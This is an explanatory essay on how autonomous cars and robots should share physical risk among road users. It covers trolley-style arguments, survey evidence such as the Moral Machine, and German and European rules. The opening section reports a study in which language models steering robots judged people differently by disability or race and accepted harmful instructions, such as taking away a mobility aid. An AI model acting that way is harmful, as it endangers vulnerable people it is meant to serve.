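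### Robots that take instructions from language models

Some experimental robots use a language model to decide what to do, which adds the risk that they will treat people differently because of who they are. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2024) tested for this by giving models robot tasks that mentioned a person's traits, such as race, religion or disability. The tasks included deciding how close to come to someone, whom to rescue and how to help at home. In one task, models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied".

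Several of these tasks distribute physical risk directly. A robot that keeps less distance from one group is more likely to bump into people in that group, and a rescue robot that ranks people determines who waits in danger. The models also accepted harmful instructions, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. Removing the aid could cause someone who can't stand without it to fall, even if the robot never exceeds a force limit.

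This early result comes from models that are now well out of date, and it covers the models' answers rather than what robots did to people. The largest differences in the FairYield driving tests came from a small model, so a household robot built on a small model to save money or work offline would need its own test.

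## Arguments over whether a machine may trade one person's risk for another's

Some changes make everyone safer. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a planner that accounted for risk lowered it for every group of road users, compared with one that ignored it. The moral dispute begins when no such changes remain and reducing one person's risk increases another's. The six main positions are to minimise total expected harm, put the worst-off person first, equalise risk, protect those who did not create the danger, give passengers priority, and never deliberately shift risk onto a bystander. The positions differ most on how to treat people outside the car who gain little from it.

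### A trolley problem spread over a million trips

Nyholm and Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for decisions about autonomous vehicle crashes. The bystander at the switch knows exactly who will die, while a developer has only probabilities. The developer must also answer for the result, whereas philosophy teachers tell students to set legal responsibility aside. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) reports Geoff Keeling's reply that trolley cases are like the ideal gas law in physics, which is useful for theory even though real gases don't all obey it. Unrealistic crash cases can likewise help people work out what they value most.

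*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) describes a statistical trolley dilemma, which arises across a whole fleet rather than in a single crash. A car's settings slightly change the chance of each kind of crash without picking a victim, and over enough trips this changes who dies. Similarly, a bull bar, the metal frame on the front of some large vehicles, protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, though the owner has no particular pedestrian in mind.

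Suppose passing slightly closer to cyclists adds one death per hundred million overtakes. Nobody would notice the difference on any one trip, but if a fleet overtakes cyclists a billion times a year, ten more cyclists die each year. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, calls this the challenge of scale.

Most safety policy assumes that raising a small probability of death is morally different from choosing a victim. Goodall notes that the US transport department valued preventing a death at $9.4 million when it compared safety improvements, yet nobody may pay that sum and then kill someone. Goodall therefore suggests that the weight given to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. If the weight grew with the square of the probability, however, one certain death would count the same as a million people each facing a 0.1% chance of death, even though about 1,000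 of those people would die.

A low risk to each person is not enough to justify a setting, because a developer who knows that ten more cyclists will die knows nearly as much as the bystander at the switch, except which people they will be. Small risks are easier to defend when the people who bear them also share the benefit, but someone who cycles every day and never takes a taxi bears the risk repeatedly without getting the passengers' protection.

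### Minimising the total

The argument for minimising total expected harm is that every life counts equally, so the best setting leaves the fewest people dead or injured. Berkey's *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* gives a case that shows how much the choice of setting can matter. A small car has stopped across a country road after swerving to avoid an animal, and a driverless SUV with one occupant cannot brake in time. The probabilities below are Berkey's, and the last column follows from them.

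| What the SUV does | Risk to its occupant | Risk to others | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 10% chance of a moderately serious injury | The small car's passenger almost certainly dies | about 1 |
| Hits a concrete wall | 30% chance of a serious injury, 2% chance of death | None to the people in the small car | 0.02 |
| Crosses the oncoming lane | 10% chance of a minor injury | 70% chance that a truck swerves into the small car, which would probably kill both people in it | about 1.3 |

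To minimise total harm, the SUV would have to hit the wall. If it put its occupant first, it would cross the lane instead, and might not touch another vehicle. Berkey points out that cars programmed to put their occupants first would look safer than they are, because they would sometimes avoid a crash by causing one between other people. Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not include such a crash unless the Waymo vehicle touched something.

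The main objection is that a total doesn't reflect who bears the harm. In Goodall's example, the car would hit the helmeted motorcyclist because that rider is better protected. Goodall also cites figures that make a woman 28% more likely to die in a crash than a man, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. A car minimizing total harm would therefore hit the man rather than the woman, and the 20-year-old rather than the 70-year-old. The choice of unit can also distort the total. Himmelreich notes that US courts base compensation partly on the victim's lost income, so a company that measured harm by what it might have to pay would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas.

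A defender can exclude such facts from the calculation and point out that the same people are not always the ones put at risk. Nobody knows in advance which emergencies they will be in, so Berkey expects that minimising total harm will usually even out the risk among vehicle occupants. Berkey mentions exceptions, such as someone who always travels along a road in the same direction, but considers them unusual. They may be unusual among drivers, but many people, such as children who walk to school and adults who cannot drive, are outside the car in nearly every emergency.

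### The worst-off person and the equal share

Under the maximin rule, a machine chooses the option that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society would choose its basic rules with the worst position in mind, and Derek Leben applied the idea to driverless cars in 2017. Someone who might turn out to be the passenger, the truck driver or the cyclist has a reason to limit the worst risk any of them could face. Because the same collision injures vulnerable road users more, the rule also tends to protect them without singling them out.

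However, maximin gives no weight to the number of people at risk. Suppose one person faces 10 units of expected harm and a hundred others face 1 unit each. Maximin favours a change that cuts the 10 to 9 and raises everyone else to 8, although the total rises from 110 to 809. Its defenders can avoid this result by accepting that the total also matters, and either applying maximin only to options with similar totals or combining it with other principles.

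Berkey starts from the principle of Fair Risk Distribution, under which developers should program driverless cars to spread the risks of the road equally among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. The main worry is that safety will go to those who can pay for it. Berkey imagines that driverless cars have 70% fewer accidents than human-driven ones, and that when the two kinds collide, people in the human-driven car die five times as often. If the average driverless-car occupant has a six-figure income and the average person in the other car earns less than most people, the software makes the inequality between them worse. Driverless taxis weaken the link between safety and wealth because passengers needn't own the car, but Berkey expected that relying on them might at first cost more than running an ordinary car.

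The levelling-down objection to equality is that a developer could equalise risk by making the safer people less safe, to nobody's benefit. Berkey avoids this by putting the reduction of deaths and injuries first and equality second, but equality then decides few cases. In the earlier invented example of a car overtaking a cyclist, the position closest to the cyclist had the lowest total risk, 7 units against 8 and 10, but gave 5 of those units to the cyclist. Berkey's ordering would select that position if there were no special reason to protect cyclists.

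### Who created the danger

Berkey thinks people in cars should probably bear more of the unavoidable danger, but doesn't defend this view in detail. They choose an activity that puts others in serious danger, while pedestrians impose almost no risk on anyone and cyclists only a little. On this view, it might be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several passengers.

Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, whose arguments Nyholm summarises, consider people's conduct instead. Everyone on the tracks in a trolley case is equally innocent, but one person's recklessness has often caused an emergency on the road, and it seems fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

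Both arguments support protecting a careful pedestrian on a crossing, but they conflict when the pedestrian is jaywalking. If protection depends on who chose to travel by car, the jaywalker still has a stronger claim than the passengers, but if it depends on conduct, stepping out carelessly weakens that claim.

Cars can't judge conduct well, because they may have less than a second to do it and can't reliably tell a reckless adult from a confused one. A crash can also harm everyone in a vehicle when only one of them is at fault. In another of Berkey's cases, a bus driver carrying 30 passengers on a cliffside road swerves around an animal into the path of a driverless car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus will probably go over the edge, with about 28 expected deaths. If the car hits the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying. Any fault for the swerve would be the bus driver's,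 not the passengers'.

John Harris objects more generally that machines should not "punish" people by condemning them to death. Supporters of the conduct argument could reply that ignoring fault is also unfair, because a careful cyclist may then suffer for a drunk driver's mistake. That is a good reason to consider fault when it is obvious and the risks are otherwise similar, but it doesn't justify leaving less room for jaywalkers. Goodall observes that a driver who takes a slight risk to avoid a jaywalker is protecting someone to whom she owes no legal duty, and most people would expect a decent driver to do so.

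### Passengers first

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, said that the company's future driverless cars would save the people inside them even if that meant sacrificing pedestrians (Morris, 2016, *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*). He argued that if a car can be certain of preventing only one death, it should do that first, and that the person to save is "the one in the car".

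After a public outcry, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, issued a correction saying that it had made no decision in favour of occupants and that making one would be illegal (Jalopnik, *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*). Von Hugo claimed that the remarks had been published without their context.

Uncertainty about outcomes is a weak argument for a fixed priority, because an expected-harm calculation already gives less weight to a rescue that might fail. In Berkey's country-road case, the SUV can also predict with confidence that hitting the wall will protect the people in the small car.

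A better argument for passenger-first cars is that if buyers reject impartial ones, more people will die in human-driven cars. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, found that people consider it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers for the greater good, but would rather buy one that protects them. Berkey accepts that passenger-first cars would be better than no driverless cars at all, but doubts that these are the only options. Companies could explain to customers that even an impartial driverless car would be much safer for them than driving themselves.

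Passengers might also claim a larger share of the safety gains because their choice of car makes the roads safer. Berkey would agree if everyone could afford that choice.

Berkey concludes that every company has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that prioritize their occupants' safety. Once one company does so, he thinks it is probably permissible for others to follow, since customers would otherwise buy from the first and the division of risk would stay the same. This seems too lenient, because a second company adds to the number of such cars unless the first could have supplied every buyer. It also gives the industry another reason to resist the ban on them that Berkey would ideally like.

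### Shifting risk onto a bystander

Most people think that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give five others the organs they need. A ban on shifting risk onto bystanders applies the same idea to traffic. Nyholm reports that Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White argue that car software should distinguish people involved in an emergency from those who are not. Under a strict version of this view, two cars about to collide may divide the danger between their occupants, but neither may swerve onto the pavement.

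Kamm imagined a harder case in 1996, a driverless ambulance programmed to reach the hospital as fast as possible even if that meant hitting pedestrians. Someone who wanted to minimise total harm would favour the ambulance if it saved more people than it killed, but the ban would rule it out. A supporter could add that everyone might agree to the policy in advance, since anyone might need the ambulance one day. But a healthy person who walks a lot might reasonably refuse.

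A car cannot follow a strict ban in ordinary driving, because every lane position puts some risk on somebody uninvolved. Himmelreich quotes Barbara Fried as saying that, of the principles drawn from trolley cases, "none can handle the problem of garden-variety risk". Supporters of a ban therefore need a baseline, such as the risk a careful human driver would impose, that a car may not exceed for someone else's benefit.

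Consent and benefit also affect whether shifting risk is fair. Goodall borrows a distinction from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. A taxi passenger is exposed but also benefits, while the company decides and benefits. A cyclist next to the taxi, or a blind pedestrian who meets a delivery robot, may only be exposed. Because no company can ask everyone on a public street for consent, Hansson's other questions are useful, such as whether the people exposed know about the risk and whether compensation could make the arrangement fairer.

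### A fleet that saves lives but endangers cyclists

The six positions differ on a fleet that reduces total deaths by a third but slightly raises the risk to cyclists. The figures below are invented and give deaths per year in one region. For simplicity, each person belongs to only one group. The wide-berth setting gives cyclists more room but somewhat raises the risk to people in cars.

| Group | Today | Fleet, standard setting | Fleet, wide-berth setting |
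|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 car occupants | 240 | 150 | 159 |
| 1,000,000 pedestrians | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| 50,000 cyclists | 20 | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 205 |

If the only choice is between today's traffic and the standard setting, the positions lead to these conclusions.

| Position | Accept the fleet? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | Yes | 100 fewer people die |
| Maximin | No | Cyclists already face the highest risk, and it rises from 40 to 44 deaths per 100,000 |
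| Equalise risk | Strictly, no; under Berkey's version, yes | The gap between cyclists and car occupants grows from 16 to 29 deaths per 100,000, but Berkey puts total deaths first |
| Protect those who did not create the danger | No | Cyclists endanger others far less than cars do, yet they lose while car occupants gain |
| Passengers first | Yes | 90 fewer car occupants die |
| No deliberate shift onto bystanders | Depends on the cause | No if the software passes closer to cyclists to protect others; possibly yes if the extra deaths are an unintended side effect |

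Rejecting the fleet means accepting 100 extra deaths a year to prevent 2 among cyclists, which is very hard to defend if there is no other option. But developers can usually change a setting, and the wide berth makes every group safer than today. That answers the objections made for cyclists, except the one from strict equality, because the gap between cyclists and car occupants still grows from 16 to about 20 deaths per 100,000. Rejecting the fleet for that reason would leave every group in more danger, which philosophers call levelling down. Those who minimise total harm or put passengers first would still prefer the standard setting. It is less clear which setting Berkey's view supports, because putting total deaths first favours the standard one, while the argument about who creates danger favours the wide berth.

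The case for the wide-berth setting is stronger, because no group bears extra risk for another group's safety. It leads to five more deaths a year than the standard setting, with nine more among car occupants and four fewer among cyclists. Its defenders must accept those extra deaths, and their case would be much weaker if there were fifty instead of five. The operator could also pay for protected cycle lanes, which might reduce cyclists' risk without adding to anyone else's.

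Himmelreich thinks that people will keep disagreeing about such choices, and that society should therefore settle them politically, as it does other conflicts of values. That is a good reason for a developer to publish the figures for both settings instead of choosing one privately. The moral arguments still matter, because voters and officials need reasons for their decisions.

### Gaps in detection that nobody chose

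Detectors miss children more often than adults, though nobody chose this gap or weighed a child's safety against an adult's. The developer is still responsible for what it does about the gap. Berkey argues that the values that would properly guide explicit programming should also guide machine learning as far as possible, so the developer can't excuse the gap by saying that the model learned it by itself.

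Nyholm recounts how the novelist Dorothy Allison, presented with a dilemma about whom to rescue with a single lifeboat, refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The same question applies to self-driving cars, because a developer can improve a detector long before any car encounters a child.

A gap in detection rates is an accident if the developer could not have known about it. But researchers have reported since 2019 that detectors miss children more often than adults, so a developer that still does not test for this has chosen not to know. If a developer has measured the gap, could reduce it or its effects at a reasonable cost, and releases the system anyway, the gap is a choice. One test of what is reasonable is whether the developer would have released the system if it missed adults as often as it misses children.

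If the company's cars still hit fewer children than human drivers do, that is a strong reason to keep them on the road during the repair, but it doesn't excuse leaving the gap unfixed. Part of the gap may remain after every reasonable repair because children look smaller to a camera, but the company still chooses how fast its cars drive where children are likely to be.

Lowering a system's performance for the group it detects better, only to close the gap, would be levelling down. A developer who replaced Cascade R-CNN with PRNet, which looked fairer in Li and colleagues' tests, would put both children and adults in more danger.

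Suppose that retraining a detector cuts its miss rate for children from 44% to 34% but raises its miss rate for adults from 24% to 26%. Maximin would favour the change if children were the group at greater risk. Total harm could still rise, however, because there are usually far more adults. Li and colleagues' images contained 591 children and 19,524 adults. Among that many people, the retrained detector would find 59 more children and miss 390 more adults, so total harm would fall only if missing a child were, on average, more than about 6.6 times as harmful as missing an adult. Missing a child may well be more harmful, since an adult is more likely to notice the car and step back, but nobody has measured how much more.

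Driving more slowly near schools avoids that trade because it gives the detector more time to find both children and adults, though it makes passengers' journeys slightly longer.

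## What the public says about sharing risk on the road

People's views on how a driverless car should share out danger depend heavily on the situation researchers describe. When somebody is certain to die, most people want the car to save the larger group, but many would rather own a car that protects its passengers. When every option carries only a small chance of a crash, people accept some extra risk to themselves, and their answers hardly vary between countries.

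### When somebody is certain to die

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of US residents in 2015, each with 182 to 451 people. Participants read about a driverless car that would run over pedestrians unless it swerved and killed its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of a sacrifice that would save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

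In the third survey, people imagined themselves in the car with somebody else. Even when that person was a family member, respondents rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of a 100-point morality scale. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 19 for one that minimised casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people think everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each person has a reason to ride in a car that protects its passengers instead.

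Participants also disliked the idea of removing the temptation with a law that requires every car to minimise deaths. In the fifth survey, average support for enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario, although people accepted enforcement more readily for software than for human drivers. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

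The law could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose that human drivers kill 300 people a year in some region, that passenger-first driverless cars would cut this to 200, and that impartial ones would cut it to 195. If requiring impartial cars delayed the switch by a year, 100 more people would die in that year, and the law would then take 20 years to prevent that many deaths.

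No one knows how long a law would delay the switch to driverless cars. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinions formed when a public issue is new might not last, and their participants had little or no experience of driverless cars. The question about buying a car also fits driverless taxis poorly, because passengers pay for a ride and the operator chooses the settings.

### The Moral Machine

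In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put similar dilemmas on a public website and collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. In each scene, a car with failed brakes could stay on course or swerve, and the visitor chose which of two groups would die. The software varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate each factor's effect, averaged over all the others.

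They measured a preference as the difference between the chances of being spared. For age, this was

Pr(spared | young) − Pr(spared | old) = 0.49

When exactly one of two groups could survive, one young and one old, people spared the young group about 75% of the time, a difference of 0.49 between the two groups' chances of being spared. Sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. People also tended to spare women over men and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. Their preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak, although that choice bears most directly on how a car should divide risk between the people inside and outside it.

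Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their preferences. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, where people also favoured women and fitter people more than elsewhere. People in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to social status. Those in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

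These comparisons can make countries look further apart than they are. The researchers standardised each country's scores before sorting the countries into clusters, so the clusters reflect how far each country is from the average compared with other countries, not how many of its people would choose differently. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three clusters. Among the 492,921 visitors who answered a questionnaire about themselves, differences in age, education, gender, income, politics and religion never reversed a preference.

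Visitors also chose to take part. The large number of decisions makes chance errors tiny, but it does not correct for who visited the site. One country supplied 448,125 respondents and another only 101. Awad and colleagues say policymakers should not treat the data as decisive, though they argue that the sample resembles the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. The pedestrians most likely to encounter those cars may be quite different.

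### Choosing a position in the lane

In December 2021, Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to make an everyday driving decision in which no one was certain to be hit. A screen showed a yellow driverless car between two other road users, and each participant could slide it left or right through 99 positions. Red bars showed the chance of hitting each road user, which grew as the car moved closer to them. The overall chance of a collision was always very small and was lowest in the middle.

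Participants had to assume that a collision would kill everyone involved, so its severity depended on how many people were in the vehicles. The neighbouring cars carried between one and five people, and in some scenes a cyclist replaced the car on the right. Some participants had to imagine themselves inside the yellow car they were positioning, while for others it was empty.

Anyone who cared only about avoiding collisions would have left the car in the middle. On average, people left it there when each neighbouring car had one occupant, but otherwise they moved it away from the fuller car. With five people on one side and one on the other, the fitted trends put an empty car about 11 positions off centre and a car carrying the participant about 8. The difference between the two trends could easily be due to chance.

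The next table uses invented figures to show how such a move changes the risks. The participant is in the yellow car, so a collision would kill six people on one side or two on the other. Moving off centre halves the risk of hitting the fuller car and doubles the risk of hitting the other car.

| Position of the yellow car (invented example) | Risk of hitting the car with five people | Risk of hitting the car with one person | Participant's own risk | Expected deaths |
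|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Closer to the car with one person | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 7 |

The move lowers expected deaths by an eighth, but it raises the participant's own risk by a quarter and doubles the risk to the person alone in the other car. A participant who makes this choice accepts some risk but imposes more on somebody who has no say in it.

In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% knew that the middle position was the safest for the yellow car, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. But the choices were less consistent than the trend suggests. According to an earlier version of the paper, when the fuller car was on the right, the average position was often so close to the middle that the difference could have been due to chance. Krügel and Uhl suggest that German drivers may have been following a habit of leaving an emergency lane.

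The sample matched the population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and federal state, but only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started the survey passed its two comprehension questions. Participants who solved a short reasoning puzzle moved the empty car about three positions further from the fuller one, so people who failed the comprehension questions might have kept the car closer to the middle.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended this research to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally diverse countries. In every country, the vast majority considered both the severity and the probability of an accident, and how people weighed the two hardly differed between countries. The social dilemma disappeared in all eight countries.

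The German participants had given a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the evidence for this was weak. In the larger study, people in no country gave cyclists more room than their greater vulnerability would justify. These answers therefore give little support to the argument that cyclists deserve more protection because they endanger other people less.

### Why the answers differ

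The two kinds of survey produced different results on culture partly because they compared different things. Visitors to the Moral Machine had to weigh age, sex, fitness and status, and their answers differed markedly between countries. The German lane task had no such traits, and the eight-country study compared how people weighed probability and severity. People can agree on how to weigh those two and still disagree about whether a child's life should count for more than a pensioner's.

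The findings conflict on how much the number of people should matter. Awad and colleagues found that people in individualistic countries favoured the larger group more strongly, whereas Krügel and Uhl found almost no national difference in the weight people gave to severity. The different ways the studies collected answers may explain some of this. If one person leans 51% towards saving a group and another leans 49%, they will choose opposite victims in the Moral Machine but put the yellow car in almost the same place. Giving both tasks to the same people would show how much the difference between the tasks affects the results.

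Krügel and Uhl explain the difference in selfishness by the size of the personal risk. Someone might enter a burning building to rescue a child if they had a good chance of surviving, but not if they were certain to die. That explanation is plausible, but the researchers also asked different questions. In the 2015 surveys, people's moral judgements were unselfish even when they imagined themselves in the car, but they became self-protective when asked what they would buy. The German participants chose where the car should drive, which is closer to the moral question. Nobody asked them which car they would buy, so their answers can't show that the gap between people's moral judgements and what they would buy has closed.

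*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* includes an experiment that could be adapted to separate these explanations. Participants programmed a car that could hit either pedestrians or a wall. For each of five levels of risk to the driver, from 10% to 90%, they set how high the risk to the pedestrians had to be before the car would hit the wall instead. Researchers could also ask which setting people would buy. If the settings people programmed and the ones they would buy matched at low risk to the driver but differed at high risk, the size of the danger would explain the difference. If they differed at every level, the question about buying would be the more likely cause.

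None of these surveys measures what people do in traffic. Moving a yellow car across a screen has no consequences for participants, while a passenger who is late for work saves time when the car risks somebody else's safety. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating their study with real money, which participants would lose whenever "their" car crashed. Losing money would still be much milder than being injured, but it would give selfish participants a reason to stay in the middle.

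### Whether a majority preference can become a rule

Krügel and Uhl propose that developers could train driving software on the judgements of a representative sample or on a popular vote. They start from the idea that imposing a risk is justified only if the people affected have agreed to it. A survey records what people think is right before they are in danger, and software can follow that judgement when a human driver would give in to self-interest.

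In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, a collection of expert reactions to the Moral Machine, Armin Grunwald argues that neither games nor surveys can show whether a norm is ethically acceptable. Grunwald, who served on the German ethics commission for automated driving, says that a poll taken after any terrible crime would almost certainly favour the death penalty. The legal scholar Silja Vöneky adds that moral intuitions can contain social prejudices, such as those about the position of women, and that a norm needs good reasons behind it.

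Moral Machine respondents preferred to spare executives over homeless people. Drivers in Austin already yielded less often to pedestrians who looked homeless, and software trained on the respondents' answers could repeat that pattern across a whole fleet.

A rule that favors the young makes an old person's life count for less, and a preference that varies between countries is a weak basis for imposing it. The rule also goes against German official guidance. It is still easier to defend than a rule that favors high status. A defender could say that the young have more years to lose, and that everyone benefits from the rule while young. No such argument works for status, since most people will never be executives. A developer can protect children without ranking lives, for example by slowing the car near schools.

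Even a harmless public preference does not mean that the people exposed to the risk have consented to it. The German survey excluded everyone under 18 or over 69, though children and old people are often on foot. About 78% of its participants drove at least twice a week, so frequent drivers' preferences could outweigh everyone else's. Averaging the participants' choices also gives the person alone in the neighbouring car no way to refuse the extra risk.

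The best reason to consider public opinion is that the public has to live with whatever rule a developer chooses. In his thesis, Krügel argues that road users should have a say in which distributions of risk are acceptable. Awad and colleagues add that even a rule all ethicists supported would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. They do not conclude that policymakers must follow the majority. But officials who refuse to give children special status should be ready to explain why, and to face public anger when a car kills a child to save someone else.

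This is a good reason to consult the public about settings that are already defensible, such as how much room to give cyclists. The consultation should include people who don't drive and show participants the expected injuries for each group. In the German results, most people did not want the yellow car to stay in the middle when one neighbouring car was fuller than the other. A planner that only minimises the number of collisions would keep it there, and the developer would need to explain why.

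## What laws and official guidance permit and forbid

Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to save the young, but German law forbids manufacturers from building that preference into a driverless car. It also requires the car to slow down for children. The two rules are compatible only if taking extra care around a child is legally different from choosing a victim in an emergency.

### The German ethics commission

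In 2016 Germany's transport ministry (BMVI) appointed a commission of 14 lawyers, philosophers, engineers and others, including a member of Daimler's board. The commission set out 20 rules in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Two months later the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

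Rule 9 covers accidents that a car can no longer avoid. It forbids any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several others, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who play no part in creating them.

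The commission resolves the apparent conflict between the ban on offsetting and the allowance for reducing injuries by considering when the developer makes the choice. While the developer is writing the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a setting that lowers everyone's risk is in the interest even of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who those few will be. Once particular people are in danger, the car may not sacrifice one person to save others.

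This justification applies only if the programming "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". In the invented fleet used earlier to compare the moral positions, the standard setting fails this condition because deaths fall by 38% among car occupants but rise by 10% among cyclists. The wide-berth setting cuts deaths by 34% among car occupants, 30% among pedestrians and 10% among cyclists, so it passes only if "equal measure" means that everybody gains something. Hardly any real setting could pass a stricter reading.

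The commission did not fully agree on cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can affect only how many of them die, such as when a car is sliding on ice into a crowd. Minimizing deaths seemed reasonable to the commission, but it asked for further study.

The commission also rejected any duty on passengers to sacrifice themselves. One of its examples shows how this can conflict with protecting uninvolved people. A car on a hillside road meets children playing ahead and can only hit them or drive over the edge. The rules do not clearly settle that case. Commission member Christoph Lütge was asked about hitting a child or an older person in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview headed "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

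### What became binding in Germany

In 2021 Germany made part of this binding by amending its road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Gesetze im Internet, 1909). The act now requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid damaging one thing or another, the system must take into account how important each is and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

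The act does not define "personal characteristics". The government's explanation in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021) gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples. The government chose a general rule because it thought nobody could regulate every dilemma in advance.

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Gesetze im Internet, 2022) is a regulation that adds details to the act. Parliament last amended the regulation in May 2026, and it still relies on the act's rules about weighing lives.

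| Choice | Ethics commission (2017) | Binding German rules |
|---|---|---|
| A person or property | The person comes first | Human life has the highest priority |
| One person or another | No distinction by personal features | No weighting by personal characteristics when one life or another is unavoidably in danger |
| More victims or fewer | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | A general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
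| Passengers or people outside | Passengers need not sacrifice themselves, but may not sacrifice uninvolved people | People outside may not rank below passengers |

The last row rules out the passenger-first car that Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes described in 2016, but it does not require a car to always sacrifice its passengers. The binding rules omit the commission's ban on offsetting, so a developer has to infer from the constitution how much weight the number of people at risk may carry.

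The regulation requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody else. It sets no such condition on braking, although hard braking can endanger people behind the car. A developer who wants to be sure of complying therefore has a reason to prefer braking.

Some of the regulation's figures affect ordinary driving. For example, when a car predicts how others will move, it must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. In the earlier following-distance example, raising the assumed limit from 6 to 10 would widen the gap from 21 metres to about 34.

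To protect passengers who are standing or not wearing seat belts, the regulation also says the car may not normally accelerate at more than 2.4 metres per second squared, though it may exceed this limit depending on the danger to the people inside and outside. If the limit also covers braking, a vehicle travelling at 30 mph would need about 37 metres to stop at that rate, compared with 13 metres at 7 metres per second squared. A shuttle bus that brakes hard for a pedestrian can throw its passengers to the floor, and the regulation leaves the developer to balance these risks.

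German authorities approve each area where self-driving cars may drive. Before approving an area, they must find that the cars will not endanger people considerably more than ordinary local traffic does. This standard limits the overall danger in the area, but a fleet could meet it while making cycling there more dangerous.

In its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, asks for a quicker way to add neighbouring roads to a self-driving fleet's operating area when the fleet's use and safety plan stay the same. That would save paperwork, but the cars would encounter new people on those roads, and a safety plan that suits an office district may not suit the streets around a school.

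The regulator can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms, so a company cannot count on keeping a forbidden weighting secret. The regulator must also withdraw approval from cars that no longer meet the act's requirements.

### European guidance and ISO 39003

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) is a non-binding report that independent experts wrote at the European Commission's request. Its first recommendation includes the principle that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The invented fleet would break this rule on its standard setting but meet it on its wide-berth setting.

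Recommendation 5 goes further and suggests that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians or cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users. In the fleet example, cyclists' deaths would have to fall from 20 a year to about 8 for cyclists to be as safe as car occupants, and the wide berth only reduces deaths to 18. A driving setting alone is unlikely to close such a gap, because human drivers, road layout and the lack of a vehicle body also contribute to it.

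The European experts doubted that regulators could specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. They proposed judging the car's behaviour by whether it follows from a continuous distribution of risk that aims at safety and at equality between categories of road users. Unlike the German commission, which treated the emergency as a special case with its own prohibitions, they treated it as an extension of everyday driving. Their approach better describes how a planner works, but it gives courts less to enforce.

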